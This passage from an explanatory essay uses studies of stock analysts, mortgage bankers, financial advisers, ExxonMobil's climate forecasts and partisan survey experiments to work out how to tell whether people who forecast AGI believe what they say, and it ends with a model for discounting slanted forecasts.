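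The evidence about affiliated analysts is better. Malmendier and Shanthikumar compared how the same analysts treated companies they were affiliated with and companies they were not. For unaffiliated companies, more favourable recommendations came with slightly higher earnings forecasts, though the link was not statistically significant. For affiliated companies, they came with lower forecasts, but in most versions of the analysis this result is significant only on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that the effect can go only one way.

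Timing supports the same conclusion. Affiliated analysts kept a "strong buy" in place 40 days longer than other analysts did, but they revised their earnings forecasts at almost exactly the same speed. They seem to have taken bad news into account in their forecasts but not in their recommendations. Optimism about the distant future doesn't seem to explain this, because their forecasts of long-term growth were also lower than other analysts'.

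Subtracting one of an analyst's reports from another removes any bias in her beliefs that affects both equally, and leaves mostly reporting bias. It doesn't show which report is closer to what she believes, because her earnings forecast and her price target may be slanted in opposite directions. Philip Berger, Chad Ham and Zachary Kaplan studied 8,860 analysts and found, according to Washington University in St. Louis, that they were more likely to lower their estimates of current earnings than to raise them (19.5% against 13%). They were more likely to raise their price targets and estimates of later earnings than to lower them (11.2% against 9.3%). This would suit a manager who wants current earnings estimates that are easy to meet and a high share price. An investor who sees an analyst's reports conflict therefore shouldn't assume that the more pessimistic one is her real opinion.

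A cleaner test would compare what an analyst tells two audiences about the same question. *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say "Buy" While Whispering "Sell"?* comes close, using Chinese analysts who publicly recommended a stock while fund managers connected to them were selling it. These managers were more likely to vote for those analysts in a Chinese "star analyst" competition. The researchers infer the unrecorded private advice from the managers' trades. This leaves some doubt, because managers might also vote for a sincere analyst whose "buy" happened to attract buyers for shares they wanted to sell.

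In 2001, staff of the SEC, the American stock-market regulator, interviewed former analysts, who all said they had understood that they could not publish negative opinions about their bank's clients. An analyst under such a rule may still like the stock she recommends, but her "buy" rating is poor evidence that she does. At Merrill Lynch, some analysts' private emails contradicted their public ratings.

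### How honest analysts could produce the same slant

Recommendations can lean towards "buy" even if every analyst is sincere. McNichols and O'Brien (1997), in *Self-selection and analyst coverage*, pointed out that analysts choose which companies to cover. As Stanford University describes their findings, analysts start covering a stock when their information is favourable and stop when it turns unfavourable, so their last report rarely includes the bad news. Companies that analysts had just added were the most profitable relative to shareholders' investment, followed by companies they dropped and then companies that no analyst covered.

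Suppose an analyst studies ten companies. She likes four, is neutral about four and dislikes two. If she publishes only on the eight she doesn't dislike, half of her recommendations are "buy" and none are "sell", though she likes only 40% of the companies she studied. An investor who averaged published recommendations would be too optimistic, even though no one misreported.

Dropping a company isn't always so innocent. If an analyst stops covering it because a "sell" rating would annoy its managers, customers who bought on her last "buy" rating keep holding the shares. She hasn't said anything she disbelieves, but she has withheld a negative opinion that they would want to know.

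Selection explains some of the slant in recommendations, but not the low earnings forecasts of affiliated analysts. Analysts who cover a company because they like it should be optimistic about its earnings too.

Analysts may also unintentionally bias their forecasts to fit their own stock recommendations. Eames, Glover and Kennedy (2002), in *The Association between Trading Recommendations and Broker-Analysts' Earnings Forecasts*, predicted that analysts would forecast earnings too high for stocks they rated "buy" and too low for those they rated "sell". They suggested that analysts might unconsciously interpret the evidence to support their goal, or might deliberately slant their forecasts to encourage trading. According to Brigham Young University, where Glover teaches, the market data were consistent with unintentional bias but could not rule out deliberate bias.

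The same researchers therefore ran an experiment with more than 150 business students, who had a reason to be accurate and nothing to gain from a slanted answer. They all read the same background on a company and its past earnings, and an earlier recommendation on its stock, then forecast its next earnings. Although the students did not consider the recommendation relevant, a "buy" made their forecasts too optimistic and a "sell" made them too pessimistic.

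Glover told BYU that it was "nonsense" to accuse analysts of raising their earnings forecasts to please managers, because a company's share price usually drops when it misses a high forecast. Malmendier and Shanthikumar would agree with him about earnings forecasts, but his argument doesn't cover recommendations, which managers do like to see inflated. The experiment shows that people can slant a forecast without wanting anything from it. Because it left incentives out, it doesn't show that incentives change beliefs, though it suggests how misreporting could turn into belief. If an analyst issued a "buy" to please a client, that recommendation might influence her next forecast, even if she tried to make the forecast honestly.

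Analysts can be stubborn for no gain as well. Beshears and Milkman (2010), in *Do Sell-Side Stock Analysts Exhibit Escalation of Commitment?*, found that analysts who had taken an extreme position on a stock stuck to it when the evidence went against them, apparently without any financial incentive to do so. Affiliated analysts who are slow to downgrade might just be stubborn. Stubbornness should make them equally slow to give up a "strong sell", though, and they abandoned those 24 days sooner than other analysts did. (Negative ratings are so rare that this last figure is uncertain.)

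### Mortgage bankers and their own houses

An analyst's statements can contradict each other without revealing what she believes. What people do with their own money is better evidence, and a house is the largest thing most people ever buy. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) uses home purchases to study the beliefs of people who worked in securitization, the business of bundling mortgages into bonds, before the 2008 financial crisis. House prices in 20 large American cities doubled between 2000 and 2006 and then fell by more than 30%. If these bankers saw the crash coming and kept selling the bonds for the sake of their bonuses, as they are often accused of doing, they had a strong reason to protect their own homes.

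Cheng and colleagues chose 400 middle managers, such as vice presidents and managing directors, from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference in 2006. They compared them with 400 stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practise property law. The analysts worked for similar firms and also earned more during the boom, but had no special insight into the mortgage market. The lawyers represented wealthy people in general. The researchers used public records to identify the homes each person bought and sold from 2000 to 2010.

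The researchers looked first for people who had timed the market by selling homes in 2004–2006. This is a demanding test, since moving is expensive and even someone who expects a crash may not know when it will come. They therefore also checked whether managers had been cautious enough to avoid buying a second home or moving to a more expensive one.

| Transactions per 100 homeowners | Securitization managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
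|---|---|---|---|
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Bought a second or more expensive home, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

The managers showed neither foresight nor caution, since they sold homes no faster than the analysts did and bought more. After Cheng and colleagues adjusted for age and for how many people already had several homes, managers made 6.8 more purchases per 100 homeowners than analysts in 2005. That gap was clearly significant, but the gaps in 2004 and 2006 were not, and managers did not differ significantly from lawyers in any of the three years. There were roughly 300 homeowners among the managers, so the 2005 result depends on about 20 purchases.

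The managers also did badly when they bought and sold homes, which lowered their returns over the whole period by 2.7 percentage points more than it lowered the analysts'. Managers at firms that issued mortgage bonds did worse than those at firms that invested in them. This counts against the accusation, because the issuers were the ones who supposedly knew the bonds were bad.

Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* objects that people who certainly expected a crash bought houses anyway. The fund manager John Paulson, who bet hundreds of millions of dollars against the housing market, paid nearly $15 million for a Manhattan townhouse in 2004 and $12.8 million for a house in Southampton in 2006. Steve Eisman, another pessimist, bought a Park Avenue apartment for nearly $7 million eight months before Lehman Brothers collapsed, and later sold it for just over $5 million.

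These examples show that one person's house is weak evidence of his opinion. They matter less for a comparison of groups, since analysts and lawyers also buy houses to live in. Paulson could afford to lose money on a house he enjoyed, but a vice president with much of her savings in her home had more reason to be careful. Fortune's point would still matter if the managers simply had more money to spend. That is possible, since among home buyers the managers' average income rose by 37% between the early 2000s and the boom, compared with 16% for the analysts.

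Cheng and colleagues tested part of this explanation by comparing the price of each new home with its buyer's income. The managers did not buy cheaper homes relative to their pay, which they should have done if they expected a crash to end their large bonuses. In 2007 and 2008, many of them sold the homes they had bought during the boom, which suggests that they had expected their incomes to last.

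The researchers could not see the managers' other investments, some of which may have been bets against housing. But such bets are expensive and unreliable, and it would be odd to make them while buying a second home. The researchers also could not tell why the managers were optimistic. Years of selling mortgages might have made them so, or optimists might have chosen the business. Perhaps a careful person with the same information would also have missed the bubble, in which case the managers' optimism was an honest error.

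### Advisers who took their own advice

Financial advisers are similarly accused of steering clients into expensive funds because those funds pay them commission. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero examined this accusation in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (2021), using records from two large Canadian firms. The records covered more than 4,000 advisers and almost 500,000 clients between 1999 and 2013, and included most advisers' personal investments.

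The advisers invested their own money much as they invested their clients'. Their own funds charged an average of 2.44% a year, slightly more than the 2.35% their clients' funds charged. Both groups overwhelmingly chose actively managed funds, where a manager picks the investments, over cheap index funds that track the market. Both also favoured funds that had recently done well. After fees, each group earned about 3% a year less than passive investments with similar risk. Even counting the commissions advisers received on their own purchases, their performance was within 0.16 percentage points a year of their clients'.

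Individual advisers who traded often or chased past winners also tended to have clients who did the same. The correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.31, depending on the habit, where 1 would be a perfect match. These correlations are modest, so an adviser's own portfolio is only a rough guide to the advice a particular client will get.

Advisers who hold bad funds themselves probably aren't doing it only to reassure clients. They lose 3% a year on their savings, which is a lot to give up for that purpose, and they would have no reason to continue after leaving the industry. In a 2018 draft, Linnainmaa and colleagues describe more than 400 people who had stopped advising clients, nearly 90% of whom kept a portfolio at their old firm. They still favoured past winners, and the funds they chose were about as expensive as before, relative to others of the same type.

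The funds that advisers bought only for themselves were worse than the ones they bought for clients. By the draft's estimate, the average adviser would have earned about 0.75 percentage points a year more by copying his clients' portfolios exactly. This also suggests that advisers believed their own advice, because someone who sold bad funds cynically would keep better ones for himself.

The test can detect self-serving advice. Levitt and Syverson found in 2008 that American estate agents keep their own homes on the market longer than their clients' homes and sell them for more. An agent earns only a small share of any extra money a client gets by waiting, but keeps all of it when the home is her own.

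So the Canadian advisers were mostly sincere, but that doesn't show that commissions had shaped their beliefs. Some of them had been clients of the same firms before becoming advisers, so Linnainmaa and colleagues could see how they invested then. The funds they bought before they had any clients had, on average, outperformed about 67% of all funds over the previous year, compared with about 64% for the funds they bought while advising. They chased past winners before they could earn money by recommending the practice, and continued after they no longer could.

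The advisers' belief in expensive funds looks more like a result of selection than motivated belief. People who think skilled managers can beat the market are probably more likely to take a job selling those managers' funds. The firms did not need to pick believers, because their advisers were independent franchisees who stayed in business if they attracted enough clients. An honest adviser who mistakenly believed in expensive funds could do well under that system. If selection is the explanation, abolishing commissions would not change what such an adviser recommends, though it might change who wants the job.

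Linnainmaa and colleagues do not rule out conflicts of interest among some advisers, or at other firms and in other countries. Five financial companies paid for part of the research, giving data and 55,000 Canadian dollars to the university where one of the researchers then worked. The finding that advisers are sincere suits the industry, although the industry is unlikely to welcome the finding that they lose their clients 3% a year.

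### Analysts who own the stocks they recommend

Some analysts buy shares in the companies they cover, but this is a weaker test of what they believe than buying a house or a fund. An analyst who puts her savings into a stock presumably likes it, but owning it also gives her a new reason to slant her reports, because she profits if other people follow her advice.

The clearest abuses date from the technology boom of the late 1990s. The SEC reviewed 57 analysts and found that 16 had invested in a company before it went public, sometimes at a fraction of the public price. Their firms then took these companies public, and the analysts began their coverage with a "buy" rating. Three of the analysts made personal trades that contradicted their published recommendations.

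Chan, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Analysts' stock ownership and stock recommendations*, later conducted a larger study of analysts who owned stocks they covered. Their sample came from research reports published by 74 firms between 2003 and 2012 (freewritings.law, 2018). Analysts who owned a stock worked harder on the company and gave investors more informative recommendations. They also set more optimistic price targets, or predictions of the share price, but they may have bought the stocks because they were already optimistic about them.

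Chan and colleagues found that 56% of the analysts who owned shares sold all of them while their own "buy" recommendation was still in force. Bradley (2018), in *Discussion of "analyst stock ownership and stock recommendations"*, notes that regulations prohibit analysts from trading against their recommendations. A sale doesn't prove that an analyst had changed her mind. She might have needed the money, or her bank may have forced the sale, since some banks banned their analysts from owning such shares during this period. Still, anyone who treated her purchase as proof of sincerity should have wanted to know about the sale.

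A slanted recommendation can still be useful to someone who knows how to read it. *Do investment banks listen to their own analysts?* (2012) found that investment banks' shareholdings followed analysts' recommendations, particularly those of their own analysts. If analysts habitually say "hold" when they mean "sell", a bank's investors can still infer from a "buy" that the analyst prefers that stock to one rated "hold". But a small investor who takes "hold" literally may keep a stock that the analyst would sell.

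### Sincere about the market, strategic about the product

These studies seem to conflict on whether finance professionals believe what they say, partly because they use different methods. The two-tongues score measures contradictions, so it can detect misreporting but reveals little about people who are sincerely wrong. Tests based on how people invest their own money are better at detecting sincere mistakes, but they can miss a lie about something the person would never buy for himself.

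The analysts and advisers also had different audiences. A stock analyst writes for large investors, who check her earnings forecasts, and small investors, who don't, so she benefits from careful forecasts and generous recommendations. A Canadian adviser talks mainly to clients who cannot easily judge his advice. His own opinion of expensive funds is already good for business, so he gains little by saying anything else. Malmendier and Shanthikumar expect that people who face two audiences with different interests will tell each something different, as when a company describes its prospects to investors and then to a union negotiating over pay.

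The biggest difference is probably in what people were making claims about. Whether house prices will rise, or whether skilled managers can beat the market, is a question open enough for wishes to influence the answer, like the date of AGI. The quality of a particular bond or company is more like Bell's bank balance. The person selling it may know the answer too well to fool herself, so if she needs to make it sound better than it is, she will have to say something she doesn't believe.

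The same person can sincerely hold one biased belief and deliberately misreport something else. Cheng and colleagues mention emails from later lawsuits in which bankers called mortgage securities garbage. Most of these bankers helped to issue the securities, and the managers who bought second homes in 2005 did similar work. A banker could believe that house prices would keep rising across the country and also know that the loans in a bond he was helping to issue were terrible. His optimism about prices might even have eased his conscience about the loans, since a borrower who couldn't pay could sell the house at a profit. Cheng and colleagues warn that their results don't show what managers thought of risky mortgages in particular.

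Financial advisers can also combine sincere belief with deliberate misreporting. *Costly Financial Advice*, an earlier paper on Canadian advisers by Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2015), reports that advisers sometimes made trades for clients that served only the adviser's interests. Most of the same advisers invested their own money much as they invested their clients'. An adviser may sincerely believe in expensive funds and still make an unnecessary trade for the commission.

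Someone's investments are therefore good evidence of whether they believe a claim only if the investments depend on that claim. If Bell has put all her savings into companies that will fail unless AGI arrives within three years, she probably believes her timeline, but she could still be lying to investors about how well her company's next model works.

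## What evidence can tell a sincere forecaster from a lying one?

Lang and Bell both tell investors that AGI is three years away. An investor who wants to know which of them believes it needs other evidence, such as their private emails, what they tell other people, or how they use their own money. In each case, the investor is looking for behaviour that is more common among liars than among believers.

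Suppose that 40% of lying executives leave an email that contradicts their public forecast, and that 5% of sincere ones leave an email that seems to, because they were joking or later changed their minds. If an investor initially thinks an executive is equally likely to be lying or sincere, finding such an email should raise the probability of a lie from 50% to 89% (odds of 40 to 5, or 8 to 1). Searching and finding nothing should lower it only from 50% to 39%, because most liars don't leave such an email either.

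Bell would pass nearly all of these tests, because she says what she thinks. The tests can show that she is sincere, but they can't rule out that her interests influenced her belief.

### What Merrill Lynch's analysts wrote to each other

A lying forecaster has a private estimate as well as a public one, and he may write the private one down. The best-known examples come from Merrill Lynch, an American investment bank. In 2002 Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, released emails from Henry Blodget's team of internet analysts at the bank. The SEC's *Complaint* against Blodget later compared many of these emails with the ratings he published.

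A Merrill rating had two digits, the first for the next 12 months and the second for the longer term. A 1 ("buy") meant that the analyst expected the share price to rise by more than 20%, and a 2 ("accumulate") by 10 to 20%. A 3 ("neutral") meant that the analyst expected the price to stay within 10% of its current level, and a 4 or 5 that it would fall. Blodget gave no internet stock a 4 or 5 between 1999 and 2001, although many of them collapsed.

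The clearest contradictions are about prices. In October 2000, shares in Internet Capital Group were trading at $12 to $15, and Blodget's published rating was 2-1, which meant a predicted rise of 10 to 20% within the year. He told a colleague that the stock was "going to 5", a fall of roughly 60%. A month later he lowered only the long-term digit of the rating, so his published one-year forecast stayed the same.

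The emails about the company InfoSpace allow a rough estimate of reporting bias. In October 2000, Merrill had a price target of $100 on the stock, which was trading in the twenties. Blodget called it a "piece of junk" and told a colleague he would love to reset the target to "$30 or something". On those figures, the published forecast was about $70 above what he believed. His belief was probably too high as well, since the stock had fallen to $8.59 by early January. The colleague, who had recently taken over as lead analyst, shared responsibility for the $100 target, but Blodget's name still appeared on the reports.

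Blodget seems to have gone from honest error to misreporting on another stock, LifeMinders. He first rated it 2-1 in September 2000, when it cost about $23. By December it cost $4, and he wrote that he was ashamed of having given the company the benefit of the doubt, which suggests he had believed the original rating. But later that month he published the same rating again.

Merrill won a contract to raise money for GoTo.com's European subsidiary and began covering GoTo's stock in connection with that work. When Blodget asked a junior analyst for an honest opinion, the analyst saw no reason to own the stock and said the banking business was the only obstacle to a 3-2 rating. The analyst also objected that ordinary customers were losing their retirement savings because Merrill didn't want to anger GoTo's finance chief. According to the analyst, Merrill's research managers wanted a 3-2 too,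 but a banker understood the plan to be a 3-1. In January 2001 Blodget published a 3-1, which told investors to expect a long-term rise of more than 20%.

Some of the other emails are weaker evidence than they look. A rating is a forecast of a share price, so an analyst can despise a company and still expect its shares to recover. When Blodget called InfoSpace a "powder keg", he was partly passing on complaints from large investors, and the colleague he wrote to replied, "I still believe in the story long-term". The SEC says Blodget's September report on Internet Capital Group was inconsistent with emails he wrote ten days later, but the share price had fallen by more than a third by then, and he could have changed his mind. Investigators also chose which emails to publish, and they had no reason to include the ones in which analysts privately agreed with their own ratings.

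Still, Blodget evidently knew that the ratings were not candid. Moss Gilmore's *Rise and fall of a rock star* quotes an affidavit from the New York investigation that describes him threatening to start rating stocks "like we see them", whatever the consequences for business. The threat would have made no sense if he had already been rating stocks that way.

InvestmentNews' *Reverse Spin* reports that Merrill first called the attorney general's conclusions "just plain wrong". Later that month, according to CNN/Money (2002), its chief executive apologised for the emails and said they fell far short of the firm's standards. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith Incorporated; Henry M. Blodget* (2003) announced the settlement. Merrill's share was $200 million, half of which it had already paid to state regulators. Blodget agreed to pay $4 million and accepted a permanent ban from the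 securities business. Neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

Executives now know that investigators can read their emails, so a careful liar would keep his real estimate out of them. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity today than it would have been in 2000. Emails to colleagues may also be written to influence them. If Lang wants his engineers to work weekends, he may tell them three years too, even if he doesn't believe it.

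### What ExxonMobil's scientists predicted

Private records are harder to interpret when they come from a large organisation. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, compared what ExxonMobil's scientists predicted about global warming with what the company told the public. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists for every forecast of future temperatures. Twelve of the documents, dating from 1977 to 2003, contained a total of 16 forecasts. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the forecasts, usually with academics, and took the other four from outside research.

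The researchers then checked each forecast against temperatures up to 2019. They counted a forecast as accurate if statistical uncertainty could explain the difference between predicted and actual warming. Ten of the 16 forecasts (63%) passed. Some documents gave high, middle and low versions of one forecast, and when the researchers counted each set of versions once, ten of 12 (83%) passed. A second method, which allowed for wrong guesses about future carbon dioxide levels, gave results between those two figures.

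On average, the company's scientists predicted warming of 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04. Academic and government scientists had predicted 0.19°C. The researchers also gave each forecast a skill score:

**skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of predicting no warming)**

A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one no better than predicting an unchanged climate scores zero. The company's forecasts averaged 67%, so their errors were about a third as large as those from predicting no change. Independent forecasts averaged 69%.

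Meanwhile, the company's leaders told the public that nobody could make such forecasts. In 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, said climate projections relied on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, called the models "not competent" in 2013. In 2004 the company said scientific uncertainty still limited its ability to judge the human role in recent warming, although its own scientists had predicted between 1979 and 1985 that the human effect would become detectable around 2000.

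Exxon denies that it knew the truth and hid it. *Exxon scientists knew almost exactly how bad climate change would be* (Borenstein and Bussewitz, 2023) quotes a company spokesman, Todd Spitler, who said that critics had recast "well intended, internal policy debates" as a disinformation campaign. Scientific American reports that he also argued that the company's scientists were only keeping pace with their field, and that the company had made more than 50 peer-reviewed papers available to the public. The company also won a 2019 trial in New York over whether it had misled people about climate change, according to *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*. Spitler has a point about secrecy, since five of the 12 documents with forecasts were published papers, but publication does not explain why the chief executive told the public that such forecasts were speculation.

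Supran called the findings "airtight evidence" that the company predicted warming accurately and then attacked the science. They are strong evidence of what the company's scientists thought, but weaker evidence that Raymond was lying, because he didn't make the forecasts. He may have distrusted the models or avoided reading about them, much as Bell avoids papers that report failures. The forecasts' accuracy doesn't settle whether he was lying, since in 1999 he couldn't have known how warm 2019 would be.

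The accuracy figures help establish what the evidence supported. The gap between that and Raymond's statements is the sum of belief bias, reporting bias and any honest error. Separating these requires evidence about what he believed.

Other documents come closer to providing it. A company scientist briefed Exxon's management committee on warming in 1977, and a 1982 briefing with a detailed forecast circulated widely among managers. A 1988 memo set out a public strategy of emphasising scientific uncertainty, although the company scientists' forecasts were only slightly more uncertain than those of outside researchers and none allowed for zero human-caused warming. This evidence makes it likely that someone at the company deliberately misreported, but it does not show who knew that the statements were misleading. Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil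 companies. This could have influenced which public statements they chose for comparison, but it does not change the temperature figures.

### Telling different audiences different things

Giving different forecasts to different listeners is evidence of lying, because a sincere forecaster should tell everyone the same thing, while a liar gains by suiting his forecast to the listener. Malmendier and Shanthikumar's two-tongues score assumes this. On the day Blodget published his first report on GoTo, a large investor emailed to ask what was interesting about the company apart from its banking fees, and he replied "Nothin". That might have been a joke, but a later exchange is harder to excuse. On 6 May 2001 he told another large client that GoTo's share price was "overdone". On 22 and 23 May, when the price was higher still, Merrill's public reports called the stock attractive.

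A contradiction between two answers doesn't show which one is sincere, or whether either is. The same is true of an analyst's conflicting reports. Lang, for example, might expect 10 years but tell investors 3 and legislators 15.

A sincere speaker can also look inconsistent. Bell might give her board and her customers different dates because she is telling the board when AGI will work in a laboratory and telling customers when they will be able to buy it. A liar can avoid inconsistency by telling everyone the same thing, and he has to if his listeners talk to each other. Chief executives have the same reason to avoid contradicting themselves, because they give so many recorded interviews that a public contradiction is easy to find. This test is therefore better for catching analysts who write private emails than executives who speak mostly in public.

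### Bets and personal stakes

Someone who believes a forecast should be willing to risk money on it. Suppose a sceptic offers Lang and Bell an even bet of $10,000 that AGI will not arrive within five years. If Bell thinks there is a 70% chance that it will, she expects to gain $4,000 on average by accepting. If Lang thinks there is a 20% chance, he expects to lose $6,000.

Bell might still refuse. She may dislike gambling, doubt that the sceptic will pay, or worry about disputes over whether a system counts as AGI. She would have to set the money aside for up to five years, and she may think that $10,000 will matter little to her if AGI arrives. Lang might accept, because $6,000 is cheap advertising for a company trying to raise millions. A bet is evidence of sincerity only if the stake is larger than what the speaker gains by appearing to believe the forecast.

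A founder's stake in her own company is a poor test of whether she believes her forecast, though founders often point to their shares as proof of sincerity. The shares may rise as soon as investors believe the forecast, and she can sell some before anyone finds out whether it was right. They also give her votes and influence over how the company develops its technology, which she might want just as much if she expected AGI to take ten years. A mortgage banker's own house is a better test of her views on house prices, because what she tells clients will hardly affect its value.

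*Henry Blodget*, an online encyclopedia article, reports that Blodget put $700,000 of his own money into technology stocks and lost most of it. He probably believed in the internet boom, but that doesn't make his rating of InfoSpace sincere.

### Paying for correct answers

Researchers can also test whether people are sincere by paying them for correct answers. When American pollsters ask about the economy, supporters of the president's party tend to give more positive answers than opponents do, even about facts such as the unemployment rate. The two groups may have different beliefs, or they may be knowingly giving answers that favor their side. If they are doing the latter, payment should narrow the gap between their answers.

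Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tried this in two national surveys, in 2004 and 2008. They asked about unemployment, the federal debt, how many people lacked health insurance and similar topics. They offered some people one or two dollars for each correct answer and others nothing. An error counted as congenial if it flattered the person's own party. George W. Bush was president during both surveys, so a Republican who guessed too low on unemployment made a congenial error, and a Democrat who did so made an uncongenial one. Bias was the percentage of congenial errors minus the percentage of uncongenial errors.

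Among unpaid people, 39.6% of answers were congenial errors and 28.1% were uncongenial, a bias of 11.5 percentage points. Among paid people the bias was 6.1 points. If payment removed the urge to cheer and changed nothing else, the part that disappeared was reporting bias and the part that remained was belief bias:

**unpaid bias (11.5) = reporting bias (5.4) + belief bias (6.1)**

The split is rough, since the margin of error on the 5.4 runs from almost zero to more than ten points. The assumption behind it can also fail. If a dollar is too little to stop some people cheering, their cheering is still counted in the 6.1, and belief bias looks too large. If payment makes people think harder, it changes what they privately believe, but the change is counted as reporting bias, which then looks too large.

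Payment probably made some people think harder. In 2008, Prior and colleagues gave a third group no money, only a message asking them to be as accurate as they could. Their bias fell about as much as the paid group's. Someone determined to mislead would ignore a polite request, so many of the unpaid people were probably answering carelessly in their party's favour rather than hiding a fact they had in mind. But neither payment nor the request had any effect on people who knew little about politics, as one would expect if better-informed people could have given the right answer but hadn't.

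*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs About Politics* (Bullock, Gerber, Hill and Huber, 2015) also found that paying for correct answers substantially reduced the gap between the parties. It is often cited as evidence of cheering, but the economist Bryan Caplan draws a different lesson from it in his online essay *The Myth of the Rational Voter*. He argues that people are irrational about politics because they lose so little by being wrong. On that view, payment corrects their beliefs as well as their answers.

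Later experiments found smaller effects. In *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, Peterson and Iyengar (2021) let people look up information before they answered. In a summary from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, they report that cheering inflated the gap between the parties only "modestly", and that payment had no effect on partisan differences in where people looked for information. A person in Bell's position might therefore answer honestly for money and still read only the sources she likes.

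In *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment*, Peterson and Iyengar (2022) offered 25 cents or a dollar for each correct answer about COVID-19. Payment did not reduce the disagreement, and they concluded that the two sides sincerely held different beliefs. But the payments were small, and Peterson told PsyPost in *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* that higher stakes for being wrong might shrink some divisions. Together, the experiments show that both kinds of bias exist, but their proportions vary with the topic and the design.

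The method is harder to apply to forecasts. A researcher can check an answer about unemployment the same day, but has to wait years to check a date for AGI. A survey respondent also gets only satisfaction from cheering, and a dollar may outweigh that. Lang gains millions by saying three years, so no prize a researcher could afford would change what he says in public. He might give his real estimate in an anonymous survey, if he trusted it to stay anonymous.

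### Before and after the incentive

If a forecaster gave the same forecast before she had any reason to slant it, the incentive probably did not produce it. The Canadian advisers who chased past winners before they had clients are an example. But an earlier forecast is useful evidence only if the incentive was absent then. A student who hopes to start an AI company may already be trying to impress future investors.

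A change in a forecast is harder to interpret, because new evidence may have caused it. It helps to compare the forecaster with people who never had the incentive. Suppose a founder expected AGI in 12 years before she started her company and now says five, while university researchers who also said 12 now say nine. New evidence could explain three years of her change, and the incentive could explain the other four. But those four years could reflect either a lie like Lang's or a motivated belief like Bell's. Even a fast change could be sincere, since the debaters in Schwardmann and colleagues' study changed their beliefs in 15 minutes.

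The end of an incentive is usually more revealing, because a liar no longer has a reason to keep up the story, while a believer still believes it. GoTo is a good example because Merrill lost its incentive on a known day. On 25 May 2001, GoTo's managers told a Merrill banker that they were leaning towards another firm to sell their new shares. A few hours later, one of Blodget's analysts sent him a draft downgrade arguing that the stock had become too expensive. Blodget replied at once that he was delighted, and used an obscenity about GoTo. He published the downgrade on 6 June, the morning GoTo announced that Merrill would not be one of its underwriters.

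The stated reason for the downgrade was true, since the share price had doubled in about a month. But the price had hardly moved since 22 and 23 May, when Merrill was still recommending the stock. Spite could also explain the timing, since an angry analyst might downgrade a stock he still liked. Blodget's email of 6 May counts against that explanation, because in it he told a client that the price was overdone.

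Incentives to slant a forecast rarely disappear all at once. An executive who leaves an AI company may keep her shares, and admitting that she never believed her forecast could ruin her reputation or get her sued. She may also have new reasons to slant what she says, such as a book to sell or a grudge against her old employer. If she changes her forecast after leaving, she might have been lying before, might be lying now, or might have changed her mind once she no longer spent her days with people who agreed with her.

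### The tests side by side

| Test | A liar would | A believer would | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private records | Write down a different forecast | Give the same forecast in private | Investigators select the worst emails; careful liars write nothing; in a company, different people may hold the belief and make the statement |
| Different audiences | Change the forecast to suit the listener | Give everyone the same forecast | Audiences may ask different questions; a liar can be consistent |
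| Bets and personal stakes | Avoid risking money on the forecast | Accept a good bet | People refuse bets for many reasons; a small bet can be advertising; shares in one's own company also bring influence |
| Payment for accuracy | Move towards the truth when paid enough | Give the same answer | Small payments leave some misreporting; payment can make people think harder and change their beliefs |
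| Statements before the incentive | Change the forecast when it starts to pay | Keep the forecast unless the evidence changes | New evidence may arrive at the same time; motivated belief can also change the forecast |
| Behaviour after the incentive | Drop the forecast | Keep it | Shares, reputation and legal risk can outlast the job; spite can replace the old motive |

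## Does sincerity change how far a forecast should be discounted?

Investors often can't tell whether a forecaster is lying, and there is a good argument that they don't need to. Lang and Bell both say three years when the evidence supports eight. If investors know from experience that such executives' forecasts are five years too short, they can add five to either forecast and get eight. The correction is the same whether the executive is sincere or lying.

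Sethi and Yildiz (2016), in *Communication with Unknown Perspectives*, offer a more exact version of this argument for sincere forecasters. In their model, a person starts with a view of her own, which they call her perspective, and combines it with the evidence she sees:

**opinion = (perspective + weight × evidence) ÷ (1 + weight)**

Bell gives her evidence more weight when it is more reliable. Suppose her perspective, the estimate she held before seeing any evidence, was two years, and she gives the evidence a weight of 0.2. If the evidence points to eight years, her opinion is (2 + 0.2 × 8) ÷ 1.2, or three years. Investors who know her perspective and her weight can work back from her opinion to the eight years the evidence pointed to. They could do this even if her perspective were absurd, as long as they knew what it was.

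They have to know her starting point accurately, though. If Bell had started from one and a half years, her "three years" would mean the evidence pointed to 10.5 years. A six-month error about her starting point therefore leads to an error of two and a half years about the evidence. Sethi and Yildiz conclude that a listener can learn more from a less informed source whose slant is familiar than from a better informed one whose slant is not. For instance, a pollster with a known lean may be more useful than one with a larger sample and an unknown lean.

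Sincerity doesn't change how far a forecast should be discounted if the forecaster's slant is known and stays the same. But a liar's slant tends to change once listeners start correcting for it, and an honest forecaster's slant is often not a fixed number of years.

### Correcting a liar

Lang wants investors to plan for AGI in three years. If they start adding five years to his forecasts, saying "three years" will make them plan for eight, so he has a reason to say "next year" instead. When they notice, they will add more years, and he will shorten his forecast further. Bell would keep saying three years because she believes it.

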